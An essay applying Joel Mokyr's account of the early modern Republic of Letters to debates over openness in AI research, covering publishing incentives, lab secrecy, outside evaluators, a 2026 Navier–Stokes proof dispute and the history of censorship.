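# Mokyr's Republic of Letters as a model for open AI research

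## Mokyr's argument and its use in the debate on open AI research

The Republic of Letters was the name European scholars gave to the network through which they exchanged and judged one another's work between about 1500 and 1800, by letter, book and journal. It had no territory or government, and its members lived under rulers who were often at war with one another. The network is central to *A Culture of Growth* (2016), in which Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, explains why sustained economic growth began in Europe. Mokyr argues that Europe grew rich because its scholars could share and contest ideas across borders and rival states could not silence them.

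People who want AI research to be open now appeal to the history of the Republic of Letters, some citing Mokyr and many without naming him. Three mechanisms from that history might carry over to AI research: scholars earned credit by publishing, divided political power protected unpopular ideas, and knowledge passed from scholars to the people who made things.

### The argument of *A Culture of Growth*

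The host of Freakonomics Radio's *This Is How Progress Happens* (2026) read out Mokyr's central claim from the book, that cultural change made the technological explosion of the West possible. It did so directly by altering attitudes to nature, and indirectly by fostering institutions that helped people build up and spread useful knowledge (knowledge of nature that can be applied to production). Mokyr told the programme that perhaps two to three percent of the labour force drives all progress, so his theory concerns a small elite and the rules under which it competed.

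Mokyr's causal chain begins with Europeans losing respect for ancient thinkers. *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (Mokyr, 2017), a paper partly adapted from the book, observes that many societies have believed earlier generations to be wiser than the living. This belief limits what newcomers can propose, because contradicting the founders can look like heresy. Europeans slowly gave it up after about 1450. The French philosopher Pierre de la Ramée wrote freely about Aristotle's errors, and the English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon compared the Greek writers on science to children, quick to talk but unable to produce anything. Discoveries also helped weaken the belief, as ocean voyages contradicted Ptolemy's geography and the astronomer Tycho Brahe observed a new star in a sky that Aristotle had held to be unchanging.

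Bacon also had a programme of studying nature systematically to improve material life. Mokyr does not think this idea was obvious. In Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he pointed out that the Romans never made spectacles, although they had glass and a literate upper class whose eyesight failed in middle age. Seneca had remarked that a glass of water magnifies what lies behind it. Mokyr admitted that he had no good explanation, but he suspects that Roman scholars looked down on manual work, did not talk to craftsmen and had no concept of progress.

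In the book, Mokyr uses the term "cultural entrepreneurs" for people who change what large numbers of others believe, and his chief examples are Bacon and Newton. Bacon gave people hope that knowledge of nature would be useful, and Newton showed that nature could be understood by using a few mathematical laws to account for both the planets and falling bodies. Newton's physics had little immediate use in workshops, but it matters to the argument because it gave later generations confidence that they could understand nature too.

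New beliefs spread only where persuading people brings some reward. Mokyr calls this setting the market for ideas, in which thinkers compete to persuade others and earn reputation and patronage. The demand came from universities, courts and rich nobles, who wanted eminent scholars and relied on other scholars to identify them. A secret discovery did not improve a scholar's reputation, so scholars had a reason to publish. The rules of argument also changed. Quoting an ancient authority lost its force, while observation, experiment and mathematics gained influence. In principle, anyone could challenge any accepted claim or authority, a condition called contestability. The Royal Society of London took as its motto *nullius in verba*, "on nobody's word".

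Mokyr admits that this market did not always choose well. The Swiss physician Paracelsus and his followers rejected the medicine of the ancient physician Galen, but their patients were probably not much better off. German chemists replaced the Greek elements with a new set that included phlogiston, a substance they wrongly believed flowed out of burning material. Chemists dropped the theory when Antoine Lavoisier's experiments exposed the error late in the eighteenth century, but the correction had taken most of a century.

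### Who belonged, and how the network worked

The Republic of Letters was the institution that set these rules. It had no formal membership. People belonged by taking part and by producing work that other members thought worth answering. Almost all were men, and most had some education, but their circumstances varied a good deal. Robert Boyle was among the richest men in England, while Spinoza ground lenses for a living. The Dutch draper Antonie van Leeuwenhoek reported his microscope observations in letters written in Dutch. The Royal Society published many of them and elected him a Fellow in 1680.

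Scholars routinely sent each other results and questions by letter, and a correspondent might copy a letter and pass it on. A few people, such as Marin Mersenne in Paris and Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary, wrote to so many others that they acted as exchanges for the whole network. Printed books brought finished arguments to strangers and were hard to withdraw. Journals came later, starting in 1665 with the *Journal des sçavans* in Paris and the *Philosophical Transactions* in London. They were faster than books and more public than letters, and their reviews described works that readers might never obtain. Mokyr describes the result as a clearinghouse through which scholars could evaluate any new idea from anywhere in Europe.

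Europe's political fragmentation protected the Republic of Letters, which had no means of defending itself. The continent was divided among many rival states, and none could control the others. The Jesuits might have liked to suppress Copernican astronomy, but they could not impose their will north of the Alps. An author in trouble could publish abroad or cross a border. Mokyr adds a second condition, a common scholarly culture, which let every scholar write for readers across Europe. Without it, fragmentation would have left thinkers isolated, with small audiences. His main contrast is unified China. He grants that fragmentation did enormous harm, including the Thirty Years War, and stresses that nobody designed the arrangement.

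Mokyr applies the same reasoning to the present. When Aventine asked him about cuts to American science funding (*Newsletter / Issue No. 49*, 2025), he predicted that the leading edge of innovation would move, mainly to China, and that the world's research would slow a little but not stop.

### Two kinds of knowledge, and the Nobel prize

By the eighteenth century, belief in progress was one of the ideas that had won in the market for ideas, and with it came the Enlightenment. Mokyr calls its practical side the Industrial Enlightenment, the effort to make useful knowledge easy to obtain and to connect scholars with makers. Scientific societies staged demonstrations, natural philosophers and artisans met in coffeehouses, and manufacturers hired scientists as consultants. The English engineer John Smeaton taught himself French to read French theorists of hydraulics, though he insisted on testing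 their predictions. Craft skill was indispensable at this stage. Leonardo da Vinci's sketches had stayed on paper largely because he lacked the workmanship and materials to build them. Eighteenth-century Britain had unusually good workmen, and the Industrial Revolution followed there first.

Mokyr explains the link between scholars and makers by dividing knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge, roughly science, is knowledge of what is true of nature and why. Prescriptive knowledge, roughly technology, is knowledge of how to make or do something. His example for Aventine was the steam engine. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers had worked out the properties of steam, realised that people live at the bottom of an atmosphere, and accepted that a vacuum can exist. Together, these propositions explained how an engine could move a piston. In the nineteenth century, Sadi Carnot, Rudolf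 Clausius and James Joule studied the engine and arrived at thermodynamics, which Rudolf Diesel then used to build a better engine.

Each kind of knowledge therefore increases the other. Mokyr points out that such a feedback loop need not settle at any level, which is why he thinks growth could continue after the Industrial Revolution, whereas earlier bursts had faded.

This work earned Mokyr half of the 2025 Nobel memorial prize in economics. The citation, quoted in Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025), was "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of creative destruction, in which new products drive out old ones and the firms that sell them. The post says all three deserved the prize but objects that the committee overstated the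 achievement, since nobody has yet fully explained growth through innovation. Historians still dispute the causes Mokyr proposes, and a prize for the general theory does not show that every step of his argument is correct.

### Three meanings of "open"

People can cite the Republic of Letters in support of quite different demands, because "open" has at least three meanings in AI. It can mean publishing methods, where a laboratory describes a system's design, data, training procedure and experiments in enough detail for another team to try to replicate the work. It can mean releasing open weights, where the developer distributes a trained model's numerical parameters so that others can run and alter the model on their own machines. It can also mean outside testing and criticism, where people who do not work for the developer examine a model and publicly report what they found.

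A developer can do any one of these without the others. It can release weights but keep the training data secret, so users have a working model but no full account of how it was made. It can publish a method but withhold the weights, which leaves a university without enough computing power no practical way to check the results. It can also let testers in under a confidentiality agreement and publish nothing, so the public never learns what they saw.

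Published methods have the clearest historical precedent, since scholars in the Republic of Letters routinely described their experiments for distant readers. Outside testing corresponds to contestability. Model weights fit less well. Their closest precedent is probably the scientific instrument, such as a telescope or an air pump, which a scholar could buy or build and use to study whatever he liked. In Mokyr's terms, weights are mostly prescriptive because they let the user do something without explaining why it works. Somebody still has to find the explanation, and a critic who has the weights can look inside the model, while one who uses the developer's interface sees mainly its answers. The comparison with instruments also fails in one respect that matters for safety, since a model can write software or give advice on chemistry to anyone who has a copy.

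### What Mokyr has said about AI

Since winning the Nobel Prize, Mokyr has often talked about AI, nearly always about what it will do for research and hardly ever about how AI companies should conduct their own. In Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up* (2025), a radio interview from the week of the award, he called AI "another tool for us to do research" and rejected the apocalyptic view of it. He worried that rapid technological change would leave institutions behind and give more power to people likely to abuse it. He was also careful about forecasts, telling Aventine a few weeks later that asking him how AI would change things was like asking Thomas Newcomen, who built an early steam engine, how that invention would change the world.

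He developed the research theme in Stockholm that December. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), he likened AI to the telescope, which artisans built and Galileo used to discover moons around Jupiter. He also wondered who would control and regulate AI, but did not offer an answer. Two days later, in the slides for his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2025), he called AI "a fabulous RA", or research assistant. The same slide includes a longer passage, which Mokyr labelled as ChatGPT's, praising AI as the best research assistant ever devised.

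The lecture bears on openness mainly through its account of institutions. Mokyr named four conditions for new useful knowledge:

- rewards for the most talented people, with no threat to those who challenge conventional wisdom;
- a competitive, open market for ideas, decentralised in both supply and demand, in which no single entity has too much market power;
- freedom for creative people to move;
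- a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent.

He judged the rewards for discovery to be greater today than ever before, but he was less sure of the rest. He warned that good ideas may not drive out bad ones on social media, and that competition between nations is a "knife-edge problem" because it stimulates science but can also end in war. The slides do not apply the condition about market power to an industry with a handful of leading laboratories, though it reads naturally as a comment on one. The written lecture, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026), closed on a similar worry. Mokyr expected science, with the help of machine learning, to be able to produce the knowledge that climate change and ageing populations call for, but he saw no guarantee that institutions would respond in time.

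In 2026 Mokyr was still both enthusiastic and uneasy about AI. On Freakonomics Radio in March, he said it could speed up science as much as the printing press had, or at least as much as the computer had. He added that people were probably already misusing it, as they had misused the first hammers.

Mokyr came closest to the debate about openness in a November 2026 episode of Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*. He said that he was very worried about the sums going into AI and the "power centers" behind them, and that the boom looked like something of a speculative bubble. One of the hosts asked whether he would still be optimistic if AI mostly regurgitated existing knowledge. Mokyr replied that much innovation recombines existing ideas, that people can only recombine ideas they know about, and that more accessible knowledge makes this easier. According to the episode's introduction,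 his fears are about institutions, including tolerance for heretical ideas and the contestability that keeps dominant firms honest, and he wants technology to move faster whether or not there is a bubble.

Mokyr's argument could easily be extended to ask AI laboratories to publish their work, but no statement has been found in which he does this or calls for the release of weights. Advocates who cite him for either position are drawing an inference. His point about access and his dislike of concentrated power over ideas support that inference. His praise of AI as an instrument supports it much less, because a laboratory could rent its AI to every scientist in the world without publishing anything.

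### Polanyi, Merton and other sources

Few writers on AI seem to cite Mokyr by name. More invoke the Republic of Letters in general terms or draw on two older theories of science, though this impression is not based on a count. The technology industry did notice Mokyr's book when it was new. The venture capital firm a16z interviewed him for its podcast, compared the Republic of Letters to the early blogosphere, and reported his view that growth today may still need conditions such as open-access science.

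Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, described a "Republic of Science" in which researchers coordinate as traders do in a market, each adjusting to the others' results without a central authority. He was explaining how science governs itself, whereas Mokyr asks why such a community arose in Europe and how it led to economic growth. The sociologist Robert Merton held that science rests on four norms: universalism (judging a claim without regard to who makes it), communism (treating findings as common property), disinterestedness and organized skepticism. In Merton's account, scientists share their findings because their community expects it, while in Mokyr's they share because it builds their reputations.

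The choice among Merton's, Mokyr's and Polanyi's accounts affects what an advocate of openness should ask for. If Merton is right, the advocate should try to repair a field's publication norms, the shared expectations about what people publish, when and in how much detail. Mokyr's account implies that such norms will not last long in a company that gains more from secrecy than from reputation. Polanyi warned against central direction of research, and his argument would apply to a government that ordered laboratories to publish as well as to one that forbade them to.

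Writers can borrow the vocabulary of a scientific republic without taking any view about laboratories. Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science*, an essay that grew out of a seminar, uses both Polanyi and Merton but not Mokyr. It is about whether AI systems, if they come to propose hypotheses and validate them in a closed loop, would be tools of human scientists or members of the republic with a standing of their own. It does not discuss whether the companies that build those systems should publish their methods.

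The blogger telescoper (2026), in *AI and the Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, recommended a paper of the same title by P.K.G. Williams of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics. Williams also draws on the centuries Mokyr studies, but compares the scientific literature to the common lands of England, which landowners turned into private property between about 1600 and 1800. The paper argues that AI makes a similar enclosure of shared knowledge feasible for the first time. In Mokyr's history, scholars gained reputation by publishing, but Williams worries that companies can now turn the published literature into private wealth, while machine-written "slop spam" wears down the communities that sustain it.

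## Publishing in return for credit

A scholar in the Republic of Letters published his findings, and anyone could then use them without paying him. Other scholars repeated his experiments or worked through his proofs and told their correspondents what they thought. If a finding held up, the first scholar to publish it got the credit, which could bring him a patron or a university post.

Scholars would not have published their findings if rivals could claim them as their own, and credit would have been worth little if patrons had ignored it. The patrons' interest is the hardest part to explain, since it is not obvious why a duke would care what foreign mathematicians thought of the one he was paying.

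### Why patrons relied on other scholars

The economic historian Paul David proposed an answer in *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’* (2001), fifteen years before Mokyr's book appeared. He distinguished two reasons for keeping a scholar at court. One was utilitarian, since rulers wanted better guns, maps and drainage. He called the other ornamental, because a famous scholar made the court look magnificent. A ruler might have to keep a useful invention secret to get the most from it, but a scholar's work could add to his prestige only if people heard about it. When Galileo discovered moons around Jupiter in 1610, he named them after the Medici and urged Cosimo II de' Medici to send telescopes to other rulers so that they could see the moons.

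Mathematics made it harder for patrons to choose scholars. A duke who could judge a portrait for himself could rarely follow the new algebra or astronomy, and he risked embarrassment if he backed a fraud or, much worse, a heretic. Patrons therefore left much of the judging to other scholars, so anyone who wanted a patron had to earn his peers' respect. From the mid-sixteenth century, algebraists wrote to one another about new results, posed problems in public and held contests. David thinks that these habits of disclosure grew out of the patrons' need for information, and that the new science alone would not have produced them.

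Rivalry between courts improved the scholars' terms. Each court wanted a more eminent astronomer than its neighbours had, but few paid enough to stop a scholar looking for a second patron. David applies the economic theory of "common agency", in which several employers share one agent. According to the theory, such contracts bind the agent only loosely to any one employer and leave him a larger share of the value of his knowledge. A scholar in that position had good reason to make his name as widely known as possible.

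David supports this account with the careers of Galileo and his contemporaries, but he does not measure how much patronage contributed. The account's main strength is that it explains why open science emerged when it did. Princes had supported learned men for centuries without getting open science in return, and David attributes the change to the new difficulty of judging mathematicians.

### Secrecy and status among scholars

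Plenty of knowledge stayed outside this exchange. In 1539 Niccolò Tartaglia told Girolamo Cardano how to solve cubic equations, but only after Cardano had sworn to keep the method secret. Cardano printed it six years later. Tartaglia's caution made sense, because mathematicians of his day won money and posts in public contests, where they could prove they could solve a problem without revealing how. A method that no rival knew was a great advantage in these contests.

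In a 1676 letter meant for Leibniz, Newton wrote a central statement of his calculus as an anagram, scrambled text that Leibniz could not read but that Newton could later unscramble to prove he had got there first. The mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026) recounts this episode in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay on AI. He describes mathematics before the Enlightenment as a private and often courtly art, in which people treated results as property and hid them. In his view, academies and journals changed this by giving priority to whoever published first.

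Craftsmen had even less reason to publish. David notes that they guarded their recipes whether or not a guild required it, and that alchemists kept their secrets well into the eighteenth century, when the new scientific societies already existed. Early patents did little to make inventors more open. Rulers mostly granted patents to attract foreign craftsmen, who would teach local people techniques already in use elsewhere.

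Historians have also questioned the picture of a community devoted to ideas. In *Impolite Learning* (1995), Anne Goldgar studied the Republic of Letters between 1680 and 1750 and found that its scholars cared a great deal about status and manners. They tracked down books for one another, forwarded letters and made introductions, expecting favours in return. How a man conducted a quarrel could matter as much as whether he was right. If Goldgar is correct, credit partly rewarded good connections and good behaviour, and a newcomer who attacked an eminent scholar took a social risk even where contestability was the official rule.

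More recent historians, including Dirk van Miert and Koen Scholten, question how far the Republic was a single community. Its boundaries were vague. Writers used the name as early as the fifteenth century, but it became common only after Pierre Bayle put it in the title of a journal in 1684. Most of the thousands of correspondents were minor figures with strong local ties. The societies they joined also varied. People founded about 2,500 learned societies in Europe between 1500 and 1800, at least 700 of them in the sixteenth century, and David reports that most of the early ones had little to do with science. Private and public exchange also overlapped. Scholars worked in their own libraries and laboratories, confided in friends, and decided case by case what to disclose.

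Mokyr's claim still holds after these corrections, but more narrowly. Publishing benefited people when patrons could not judge the work themselves and the finding would have earned little as a secret. It seldom benefited dyers or glassmakers, and it reliably benefited mathematicians only after journals and academies had replaced the contest. Mokyr's argument requires only that enough people had a reason to answer one another, even if they did not form a single harmonious community. But the history gives little support to the belief that researchers will publish simply because they are researchers.

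### When a laboratory gains by publishing

An AI laboratory makes a similar choice with larger sums at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory finds a better way to train models, and that a paper about it would bring $20 million in improved reputation and easier recruitment. Rivals would need twelve months to discover the method themselves but only three to copy it from the paper, so publishing shortens the laboratory's lead by nine months. If the laboratory has little to sell, each month of lead might be worth $1 million. Publishing then costs it $9 million and brings in $20 million, so it publishes.

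A few years later the same laboratory has a popular product, and each month of lead is worth $50 million. Even if a paper now brings $40 million in reputation and recruitment, publishing would give up a nine-month lead worth $450 million, so the laboratory keeps the method to itself.

Publishing can become the better choice again if secrets leak. Suppose that staff who move to rivals take their knowledge with them, so the rivals would have the method within three and a half months anyway. Publishing then shortens the lead by only half a month, a loss of $25 million, which is less than the $40 million gain.

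This sum leaves out the benefit to everyone else, so a laboratory could lose by publishing a method even if it saved other researchers billions of dollars. A laboratory may also withhold a finding because it is dangerous. Or it can take roughly Newton's approach and announce a record score on a test without explaining how it trained the model. It then gets credit for being first and keeps most of its lead.

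David's distinction between utilitarian and ornamental motives for patronage helps explain why the balance has shifted. Investors in AI companies are utilitarian patrons, and they can judge a laboratory by its sales figures without asking other scientists. The ornamental motive remains, mainly in recruitment, because good researchers want to work where other good researchers do.

### From open papers to embargoes

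In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and other companies, including OpenAI, built their products on it. At the time, it was normal for a leading laboratory to publish a method like this.

Many people in the field argued then that research norms would keep companies from staying secretive. They reasoned that AI researchers came from universities and expected to publish, so a company that forbade it would lose them, and they would take its secrets to their next employer. Apple seemed to confirm the argument in December 2016, when it said that its AI researchers could start publishing after years of near silence. In the invented calculation, these pressures raise the value of a paper and reduce the value of a secret.

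The pressures to publish did not disappear, but the value of a lead grew much faster. In March 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its report on the model, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and making researchers persuade several colleagues before they could publish. An embargo is milder than a ban, since the paper may still come out once the lead has lost most of its value. That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, some of them at FAIR, the research group that had published freely since 2013. The cuts left fewer people whose main job was to publish, though they do not show that Meta forbade anyone to do so.

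The broadest evidence comes from John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his colleagues. They looked at all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that had existed between 1998 and 2025. 许 (2026) describes the method in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), a Chinese news report. The team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, and kept those with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, as a sign that the company had contributed substantially. This left 2,077 publications, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints.

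More than half of the companies had none. The top 5 percent, about sixteen companies, received over 90 percent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 percent. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the test. Ioannidis finds it paradoxical that an industry that says it is reshaping science adds so little to the scientific record, and he objects that outsiders therefore cannot tell which of its claims are true. He had made the same complaint in 2015 about the blood-testing company Theranos, whose technology proved to be fraudulent.

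Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, pointed out that start-ups move faster than peer review and that many release their work as blog posts and technical reports, sometimes with code or data. The team tracked none of these. Ghosh thinks the place of publication matters less than whether a company releases enough for others to check the work and build on it. This is a serious objection, because a thorough technical report makes research more contestable than a thin conference paper does. The count is also limited because many of the 317 companies probably sell applications and have little research to report, and because groups inside large listed companies, such as Google DeepMind and FAIR, appear to fall outside the sample. The published figures don't show whether these companies used to publish more, so the evidence of decline comes from the individual laboratories.

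Other researchers who commented on the study were not surprised. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, but an AI company often gains very little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta said, in a passage reproduced by the blog Roughly Daily, that "the company's job is to advance money." He called the transformer paper a warning to the industry because Google patented parts of the technology and nobody paid Google for it.

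### The dispute over evaluators' reports

If laboratories publish less, outsiders who test their models become more important. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would welcome independent evaluators inside their companies. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions for this, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them.

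Both companies were less generous in private negotiations. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), published on October 13, they had sought a large say in what evaluators could make public, because they feared for their trade secrets. Stan (2026) summarises the details in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Two people who knew about the talks said that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, though one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. The companies worried that evaluators might take secrets to a competitor, and proposals included having staff watch the evaluators at work and forbidding them to work at two laboratories at once.

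Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that returning evaluators chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms until they knew its models better. OpenAI denied that it was asking for approval over entire reports. By its account, the company normally takes out confidential details, and an evaluator is free to tell readers about any large cuts.

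A trade secret can be a good reason for a cut, and a note that OpenAI removed something is better than silence. Even so, letting OpenAI make cuts weakens the independence that made peer opinion useful to the patrons David describes. A duke could trust other scholars' judgement of his astronomer because the astronomer could not edit it. Readers of an evaluator's report need the same assurance, and so does the evaluator, whose reputation depends on it.

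### The Navier–Stokes case

In September 2026 a dispute about credit divided AI companies and mathematicians. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether the equations' solutions always stay smooth. On September 8, OpenAI proved that for some smooth starting states and smooth outside forces, the solution breaks down within a finite time. About ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI released 166 pages of argument and 616,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

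Twelve hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had published a statement about his year of work with Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, on the same problem. In August, with help from AI, the two had proved a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Their proof extended a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years with pencil and paper.

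Gamburd collects the competing accounts in his notes, including OpenAI's. The company started its run on September 1 after a false rumour that others had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Buckmaster had been using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI first said anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later it said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different, that OpenAI had offered to let the pair announce first, and that their accusations of plagiarism were unfounded. OpenAI soon conceded priority on the Euler equations and did not claim the prize.

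No public evidence shows that OpenAI's agents copied unpublished work, and even Buckmaster and Alpöge have described the proof's origins differently. Gamburd cites the mathematician Elchanan Mossel, who argues that as long as the training data and the record of prompts remain closed, nobody can test whether a model reasoned its way to a result or reproduced something it had been given.

OpenAI's conduct fits David's distinction between ornament and use. A theorem about fluids brings prestige but little revenue, so the company published the proof at once, in more detail than it gives about its commercial models. The model that found the proof is worth a great deal of money, and the company kept it to itself.

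Gamburd is concerned because he expects mathematicians to hide their abstracts until their proofs are complete, which he calls "the road back to Tartaglia". A mathematician could once announce a result before the full proof was ready, because rivals would need months or years to catch up. If a company can start ten thousand agents on the strength of a rumour, it could finish the proof before the mathematician does. Gamburd notes that Alan Turing made a similar prediction in 1947, when he said that mathematicians whose jobs were threatened by machines might surround their work with mystery.

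His argument about incentives is persuasive, but it is a forecast, and he gives no count of mathematicians who have begun to hide their work. Some of the evidence points the other way. Alpöge and Buckmaster released papers and computer-checked proofs that same month, and Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, thinks the attribution problems are serious but temporary. Gamburd also thinks mathematicians still have bargaining power, since OpenAI wanted their recognition. He wants them to refuse to accept any proof that no human understands, and to cooperate with whichever company respects their rules. That would put mathematicians in the position of David's scholars, with rival patrons competing for them.

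Gamburd and Mokyr both hold that credit for publishing led scholars to stop keeping their work secret. But Gamburd does not cite Mokyr, so his essay does not count as an application of Mokyr's model. He takes the phrase "Republic of Letters" from the French mathematician d'Alembert and refers to Niall Ferguson's *The Square and the Tower* for the Republic's history as a network.

### Credit and the enclosure of common land

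Gamburd also compares AI companies' use of the mathematical literature to enclosure, a comparison Williams develops in the paper telescoper recommended. Williams also explains why people contribute to a commons. Scientists and open-source programmers will do a great deal of work for slight rewards if their community can accept good contributions and turn away bad ones. The community must also defend itself against "defectors", who take its wealth for private gain. Williams counts AI companies among them, and cites research estimating that if they had to pay for the production of their training material, it would cost more than everything else in building a major model.

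Villagers lost a field when a landowner fenced it, but anyone can still read a paper after a company has trained a model on it, a weakness in the comparison that Williams partly concedes. Private profit from published knowledge is not new either, and Mokyr counts it among the great benefits of the eighteenth century. The more specific danger is that scholars will lose credit. A manufacturer who read a scholar's book knew whose book it was, but someone who gets the same idea from a chatbot may never learn the author's name, and so cannot cite or recommend the author. Money does not easily replace credit. The largest payment Williams mentions, Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion with book authors, followed a ruling about pirated copies and gave nobody credit for an idea.

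## Divided power and the suppression of ideas

Credit gave scholars a reason to publish, but it did not protect them from a bishop or king who wanted them silent. Mokyr's second mechanism, Europe's political fragmentation, explains why so many unpopular thinkers still got a hearing. A ruler who banned a book had no power over printers in neighboring states.

### Foreign printers and rival patrons

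Mokyr describes the censors' difficulty as a coordination problem. Conservatives in every state had to act together to wipe out an idea, but war and religion divided them. Some Catholics welcomed the new science, and many Protestants disliked it. Writers learned to exploit the rivalries between powers.

Galileo's last book is a well-documented case of an author evading a ban by publishing in another country. In 1633 the Roman Inquisition condemned him for defending the view that the Earth moves, confined him to his house near Florence and banned the printing of his works. The Elzevir firm of Leiden, in the Protestant Dutch Republic, printed *Two New Sciences* in 1638. In the dedication, Galileo pretended to be surprised that the printers had obtained the manuscript.

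Rulers also competed for scholars. In 1666 Louis XIV and John II Casimir of Poland both offered lucrative posts to Vincenzo Viviani, a mathematician and former pupil of Galileo. The Grand Duke of Tuscany kept Viviani by appointing him court mathematician. Such offers depended on a reputation abroad, so borders alone did not protect a scholar. Famous refugees could expect "a warm welcome and a nice pension", but unknown ones were a burden to their hosts.

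Europe's political division also harmed people outside Europe. Mokyr accepts that constant fighting among European states improved their weapons, and that Europeans then used this advantage to conquer and enslave others.

### The comparison with China and India

*A Culture of Growth* uses China as its example of a unified state without rivals. The imperial government was by far the most attractive employer of educated men, and it chose them by examining them on the Confucian classics, so ambitious young men spent years mastering approved texts. A scholar who offended the emperor had no neighbouring court to go to. In the 1770s and 1780s, the Qianlong emperor's officials destroyed more than two thousand works while compiling an imperial library. Song Yingxing's illustrated encyclopaedia of crafts, printed in 1637, dropped out of circulation under the Qing dynasty, and Chinese editors in the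 1920s had to work from a Japanese edition. That edition had preserved the book, but it had been of little use to Chinese readers in the meantime.

India had many competing courts that supported scholars, but in Mokyr's view it lacked a shared network in which scholars could have their ideas tested and become known across the subcontinent.

Historians have objected to both halves of this comparison. Benjamin Elman's research on Qing scholarship describes a lively community in the lower Yangzi region whose members exchanged findings and demanded evidence. One of them, Yan Ruoqu, showed that several revered chapters of the *Classic of Documents* were forgeries, so Chinese scholars could evidently contest authority under a single emperor. Mokyr replies that this movement put most of its effort into ancient texts and too little into nature. That fairly describes much of the work, but it shifts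 the explanation from censorship to what scholars found interesting or what won them respect.

Peer Vries, a historian of the global economy, has shown that the Qing state raised much less tax per head than Britain and had far fewer officials for its population. A government with so few officials could frighten prominent writers, but it could hardly supervise everyone who did experiments. The Song dynasty is also a problem for Mokyr's argument, because China was unusually inventive between 960 and 1279 under an imperial government with an examination system. Defenders of Mokyr can answer that the Song had powerful rivals to the north, though those rivals did not give Chinese scholars a choice of courts comparable to Viviani's.

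Sheldon Pollock's studies of Sanskrit learning weaken the claim that India lacked unity. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, scholars in Banaras and elsewhere wrote for readers across the subcontinent, and some described their own work as new. Prasannan Parthasarathi goes further and argues that India and Europe were at comparable levels of development as late as 1750. Mokyr rejects this, asking why, if it were true, no Indian company set out to exploit Europe's political divisions as the British exploited India's.

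These objections leave fragmentation as one plausible cause among several. China, India and Europe differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of fragmentation, so evidence from within Europe is more useful.

### Measuring the effect of censorship in Italy

The economists Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix provide such evidence in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023). They collected data on members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, estimated each member's quality from his publications, and recorded whose work the Church had banned. When censorship began, the banned authors were better scholars on average than those the Church left alone. Both this gap and the share of authors the Church censored shrank over time.

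Blasutto and de la Croix suggest that censorship itself caused both changes, which could otherwise look like signs that the censors had relaxed. In their model, each new scholar learns from the books available to him and chooses whether to produce work that complies with Church doctrine. A ban removes some of those books. It also makes forbidden subjects less rewarding, so talented people move to safe ones, and the censors eventually have fewer good books to ban.

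The economists fitted the model to the data and calculated what would have happened without censorship. They concluded that censorship reduced the average log publications per scholar by about 30 percent. They used logarithms to keep a few very prolific authors from dominating the average, so the figure does not mean 30 percent fewer books. About half the loss came from missing books and half from scholars choosing safer work.

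The estimate depends on the model, since nobody can observe an uncensored Italy. Plague and the decline of Italian trade also hurt scholarship in these years, and they might account for more of the loss under a different model. Still, the result supports Mokyr's point that borders did little to protect scholars when the authorities on both sides cooperated. Italy was divided into many states, but the Church operated in all of them. Even Venice, which guarded its independence from the pope, handed the philosopher Giordano Bruno over to Rome in 1593, and the Inquisition had him burned in 1600.

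### Ten independent decisions

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this cooperation. Suppose that ten states act independently and that each has a 90 percent chance of suppressing a certain book. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

The book therefore has about a 65 percent chance of appearing somewhere, although every one of the ten states is a fairly effective censor.

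Now suppose that ten AI laboratories each know how to build a dangerous tool, and that each has a 90 percent chance of keeping the method secret. The chance that the method gets out is again 65 percent. For the group to have a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret, each laboratory would need about a 99 percent chance of keeping it.

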